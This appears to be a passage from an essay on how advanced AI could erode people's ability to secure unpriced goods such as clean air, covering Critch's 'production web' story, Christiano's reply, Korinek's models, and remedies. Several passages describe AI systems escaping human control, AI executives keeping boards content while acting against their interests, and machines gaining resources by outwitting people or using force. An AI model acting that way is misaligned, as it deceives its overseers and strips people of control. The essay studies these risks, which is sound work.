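In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) imagines where this competition could lead. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find it can do almost their whole job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without outside input. Critch calls this network the production web.

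For a long time, people benefit because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices, which also makes it hard to prove harm in court. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

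The story resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. Output rises for years because the companies are trying to increase it, but the air is no longer protected once nobody can make the companies consider it. A growing supply of cheap goods would therefore be poor evidence that unpriced goods were safe.

Critch varies the details to show that they don't change the ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand reports on how the companies' aims will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and the economies of those countries boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. He concludes that correcting one company or one AI system may not be enough,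 and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the story doesn't explain why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI system really served them. An AI chief executive that cared about them would tell the board what was going wrong, and would work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories. Critch replied that boards would tell their AI executives to stop consulting them, because consultation is slow and their rivals had given it up. Every board might want all companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. Christiano thinks that if an AI executive keeps its board content while acting against what the board really wants, it is badly designed, and researchers should fix that directly.

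He also doubts that looking after people would cost a company so much that it would lose out to competitors. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income an owner reinvests. Most owners reinvest 99 per cent, but one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. When the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold, her wealth has grown about 6,900-fold, so her share of the economy has fallen by less than a third.

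Others in the debate pointed out that powerful governments already regulate companies over much smaller dangers than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear about the danger and have strong reason to act. This is a good reply to the story's ending, but a weaker one for slow, ordinary pollution, which governments have often knowingly tolerated.

Christiano's reply is also more reassuring for shareholders than for a company's neighbours. An AI system that served a mill's owners perfectly would have no reason to fit pollution filters for nearby residents who own no shares, unless the owners cared about those residents or the law required filters.

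### Machines that compete for land and energy

AI systems can affect people without being hostile to them, simply by using things that people need. The economist Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes humans and machines in the same terms. Both supply labour, and both absorb part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and increase their numbers. People eat food, while machines use electricity and replacement parts. In his model,

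Xₕ + Xₘ = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

where the subscripts h and m stand for humans and machines. X is the output that each group absorbs, L is its labour and A is its productivity. F gives total output, and T stands for things that nobody can make more of, such as land.

If machines produce more than they use, adding more of them can support more people. The danger is that machines compete with people for land. Suppose a field would earn its owner $2,000 a year growing food or $20,000 covered in solar panels for a data centre. The owner would choose the panels. If enough landowners do the same, food becomes expensive even though total output has grown.

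Korinek says in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business) that an economy of, by and for the machines is possible and wouldn't need humans to function. In his account, machines don't need to be conscious to gain a larger share of resources. They can do it by starting with more, being more productive or saving more patiently. They could also do it outside the market, by outwitting people or using force.

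*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a related model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines tend to multiply too fast. If buyers can't reliably tell these machines from ordinary ones, prices fail to direct resources to the right uses. Neither model estimates how likely this is.

Korinek sees early signs of machines acting as a separate group: rising prices for programmers and land in Silicon Valley, and the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018. This evidence is weak. The server farms processed people's searches and showed them advertisements, and the profits went to human shareholders. His proposed remedies are easier to apply to the real economy: a regular subsistence income for people, some property that only humans may own, and policies that steer technology toward helping people.

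### An illustration with AI-held income

The household example from earlier shows how much the division of income could matter. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Treat everyone as one household that decides together, with g = 2 and b = 0.01. When total output was 11, the household received all of it, consumed 10 and spent 1 on the amenity. Now output has grown to 1,100, and AI systems hold whatever people don't receive:

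| People's share of output | Their income | Their consumption | Their spending on the amenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,100 | 285 | 815 |
| 50% | 550 | 190 | 360 |
| 10% | 110 | 66 | 44 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 1 |

If people receive 1 per cent of output, they spend as much on the amenity as they did when the economy was a hundredth of the size. That would be enough if the damage hadn't grown. But if damage grows in step with output, preventing it now costs 100 instead of 1. People who receive all the output could pay that eight times over, while those who receive 1 per cent could cover only a hundredth of it. To spend 100, people would need an income of 200, or about 18 per cent of output.

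People with 1 per cent are no poorer than before, so their disempowerment is relative. If competition for land and energy then doubled the price of everything they buy, their income would buy only what an income of 5.5 bought before. They would buy about a quarter as much of the amenity as before, and their disempowerment would be absolute.

The result depends on g. If g were 0.59, the elasticity from the worldwide surveys, and people again started by spending 1 out of 11, they would spend only about 16 when they received all the output. Their spending would fall behind the damage, as it did for the invented city's residents at that elasticity. An unequal division of income would make the problem much worse.

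It also depends on the damage growing as fast as output. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) expect roughly this if AI causes explosive growth. They argue that when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners tend to produce more instead of keeping the savings, so the extra output would probably do more damage than the efficiency prevents. American factories after 1990 are a counterexample, but only for the pollutants that the law covered.

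### When the polluter has to pay

If people had a legal right to clean air, and courts required producers to prevent the damage, producers would spend 100 of their 1,100 on prevention, whoever owned the producers. The air would be equally clean whether people received all the output, 1 per cent of it or none. Prevention would take up about 9 per cent of output, the same proportion as when output was 11 and people paid for prevention themselves.

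The caps on resource use that O'Neill and colleagues recommend would work similarly. A cap on the water that data centres may take applies no matter how much AI systems would pay for more.

Whether people can sell their right to clean air affects how clean the air stays. Once producers pay for prevention, people with an income of 11 can consume all of it. With the same preferences, they would accept a payment of about 0.9 to let the amenity fall by half. If that saved the producers 50, the producers would be eager to make an offer, and people who bargained together could demand far more than 0.9. The sale would leave people better off by their own standards, but the air would be dirtier. A right that nobody can sell protects the air, including for children who would have had no part in the bargain.

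Enforcing the right also requires inspectors with access to the mills and companies that obey the courts. In one version of Critch's story, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war. Long before that point, owners with 99 per cent of the income could pay for more lawyers and campaigns than everyone else, and a state funded by AI companies' profits might hesitate to fine those companies.

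A law can outlast the demand that produced it. The Clean Air Act required the American government to act on pollution years after the issue had dropped down the list of public concerns. The public could therefore pass strong laws while companies and governments still need people. But a fixed law covers only the harms its authors knew about. If scientists discovered a new pollutant after people had lost their influence, those in power might have no reason to add it to the law.

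### Owners who still breathe the air

If machines generate most of the income, it could still go to the people who own them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can replace workers almost completely, income will go to whoever owns capital, and inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. Such an economy would still have human owners, some of them enormously rich, who wanted clean air and quiet.

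Whether a few owners could replace the demand of a whole population depends on how quickly their willingness to pay rises with income. In the earlier example, 1,000 households, each with an income of 200, together chose 100,000 units of a shared amenity. If one owner received their entire income and had the same preferences, with g = 2, he would buy about 196,000 units for himself, and everyone else would enjoy them too. At the surveys' elasticity, a single rich owner would instead pay far less than the households would have paid together.

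Even a very high elasticity might not help the other residents, because a rich owner can instead move to a cleaner town or filter the air in his house, as better-off families in Delhi do. Ownership therefore replaces lost wages more reliably when it is widespread. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas suggests public funds that give everybody a stake in the growing income from capital, citing the Alaska Permanent Fund as an existing example.

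Owners also have to keep control of what they own. Someone who holds shares through an AI fund manager, in a company with an AI chief executive, may receive her full dividend without ever influencing how the company treats its neighbours. She could use the dividend to campaign politically for cleaner air, but owning the shares would make little difference.

### Work that people want other people to do

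People might also keep earning wages because customers want a human to do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) argues that AI will make mass-produced goods cheap and leave people with more to spend on teaching, care, hospitality, therapy and crafts. He calls these the relational sector, because customers are paying partly for the person who provides the service. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

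Something similar happened after farming became more productive. About 40 per cent of American workers worked in farming in 1900, and less than 2 per cent do now. People can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things, and workers moved to the industries that supplied those things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that income effects account for more than three quarters of such shifts between industries. He also notes that the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth in 2022, and that the gap was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

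Trammell doubts that this will protect workers' share of income. Richer people have long spent more than poorer ones on human performers, and people today are far richer than in the Middle Ages, yet performers' share of total spending is still close to zero. He thinks this is because inventors kept creating new things to buy. AI could speed up such inventions, so today's billionaires may be a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich. Imas replies that performers are too narrow a test, because care and education are much larger parts of the economy. He claims only that workers' share of income won't fall to zero, not that it will stay at its present level.

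In the illustration, people could pay for almost none of the damage if they had 1 per cent of output, and for all of it if they had 20 per cent. Both cases fit Imas's claim that labour's share won't fall to zero, although he expects it to stay substantial.

His evidence about what rich people want is also less encouraging for shared amenities. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an object once they learned that some others couldn't get it. In another experiment, being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent, but of AI-generated art by only 21 per cent. This helps explain why customers might go on paying human artists. But a city's clean air can't be exclusive, and if people increasingly spend their money on things that others can't have, less of it may go to things that everyone shares.

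### AI agents acting for residents

AI systems could also help people get unpriced goods. An agent that served a household well might check local air monitors, explain the health risks and identify the mill responsible. In the Delhi experiment, information about the harm raised demand for clean air, and a trusted AI adviser might have a similar effect on a much larger scale.

Agents could also help neighbours act together. In the invented city, 100,000 households would each pay $300 to halve the smoke, and the filters cost $25 million. Their agents could draw up a contract that charges each household $250 and takes effect only if every household signs. No household could then leave the others to pay for the filters, and each would get an improvement it values at $50 more than it paid. Without agents, organizing such a contract would probably cost too much.

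In practice, somebody would refuse. If the contract needed only 90 per cent of households to sign, each that signed would pay about $278, and every household would have a reason to hope to be among the 10 per cent who paid nothing. An agent completely loyal to one family might advise it not to sign, which could serve the family well but might not help the neighbourhood. In the experiments with shared pools of money, some of the reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones.

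A council can make everyone contribute, so agents might do more good by helping residents organize and win votes. But the mill owner would have agents too, and they could help him find a gap in the rules. Agents also can't bargain with money their users don't have, so if the households' incomes fell back to what they were before the city grew, their agents couldn't raise enough for the filters.

### Why a slump is a different worry

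Some people worry that if AI takes people's jobs, nobody will be able to buy what the machines make. Imas illustrates this with an island where 100 workers and ten owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten of each a day. When machines take over all the work, the workers earn nothing, so only the owners can buy food, and they want a total of 200 fish and coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but most of them stand idle.

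In a numerical example, Imas assumes that workers spend 90 per cent of each extra dollar they earn and owners 20 per cent. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, output falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce more than before. He considers this unlikely, because it requires workers to lose nearly all their income, owners to want nothing new, firms to find nothing worth investing in, and governments not to respond.

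Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also find that automation can cause a slump by moving income from workers to owners, who spend less of it. In their model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by lowering interest rates, unless rates are already near zero. Governments can help by subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labour. Fornaro and Wolf argue that these policies could determine whether a slump happens, but they don't predict one.

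A slump means the economy produces too little, but the production web could grow quickly, with companies buying from one another, while people lost control over what it made. A policy that cured the slump might even make the air worse, because idle mills would start producing smoke again. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms' investment drives the recovery at first, and nothing ensures that they invest in filters. Imas similarly distinguishes output from welfare, and says that GDP figures are the wrong place to look for the harm AI might do to people.

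### How far this has gone, and who might stop it

None of these changes has gone very far in the United States. The shares of consumer spending and labour income that Kulveit and colleagues cited in 2025 had long been fairly stable. But investment in AI has grown enormously. The data centre in Clarksville, Arkansas, will cost $6.6 billion, about a third of what technology companies spent on all their data centres in 2018. Human executives ordered the new buildings and expect people and firms to pay for what the buildings produce, so the investment doesn't make AI systems buyers in their own right.

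These statistics would show a large fall in people's share of income, but they could easily miss a loss of control. The purchases still count as consumer spending when an AI agent does all of a family's shopping, and a mill's profits still count as its owner's income when an AI manager decides how the mill runs. To measure delegation, statisticians would need to ask who made the decisions and whether anyone could have overruled them.

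People may also resist before the changes go much further. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret new technology, argue over it and form movements, and countries may adopt it at different speeds. He thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden social change, perhaps before the technology arrives.

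The votes against data centres in 2026 fit his argument, since opposition appeared while the companies were still building. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it may fail because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In these votes, residents won nearly every time despite being heavily outspent, so money doesn't always decide the result. But those residents could vote on something they could see being built near their homes. There is no comparable vote when a company lets an AI system choose its suppliers or a family lets one choose its investments.
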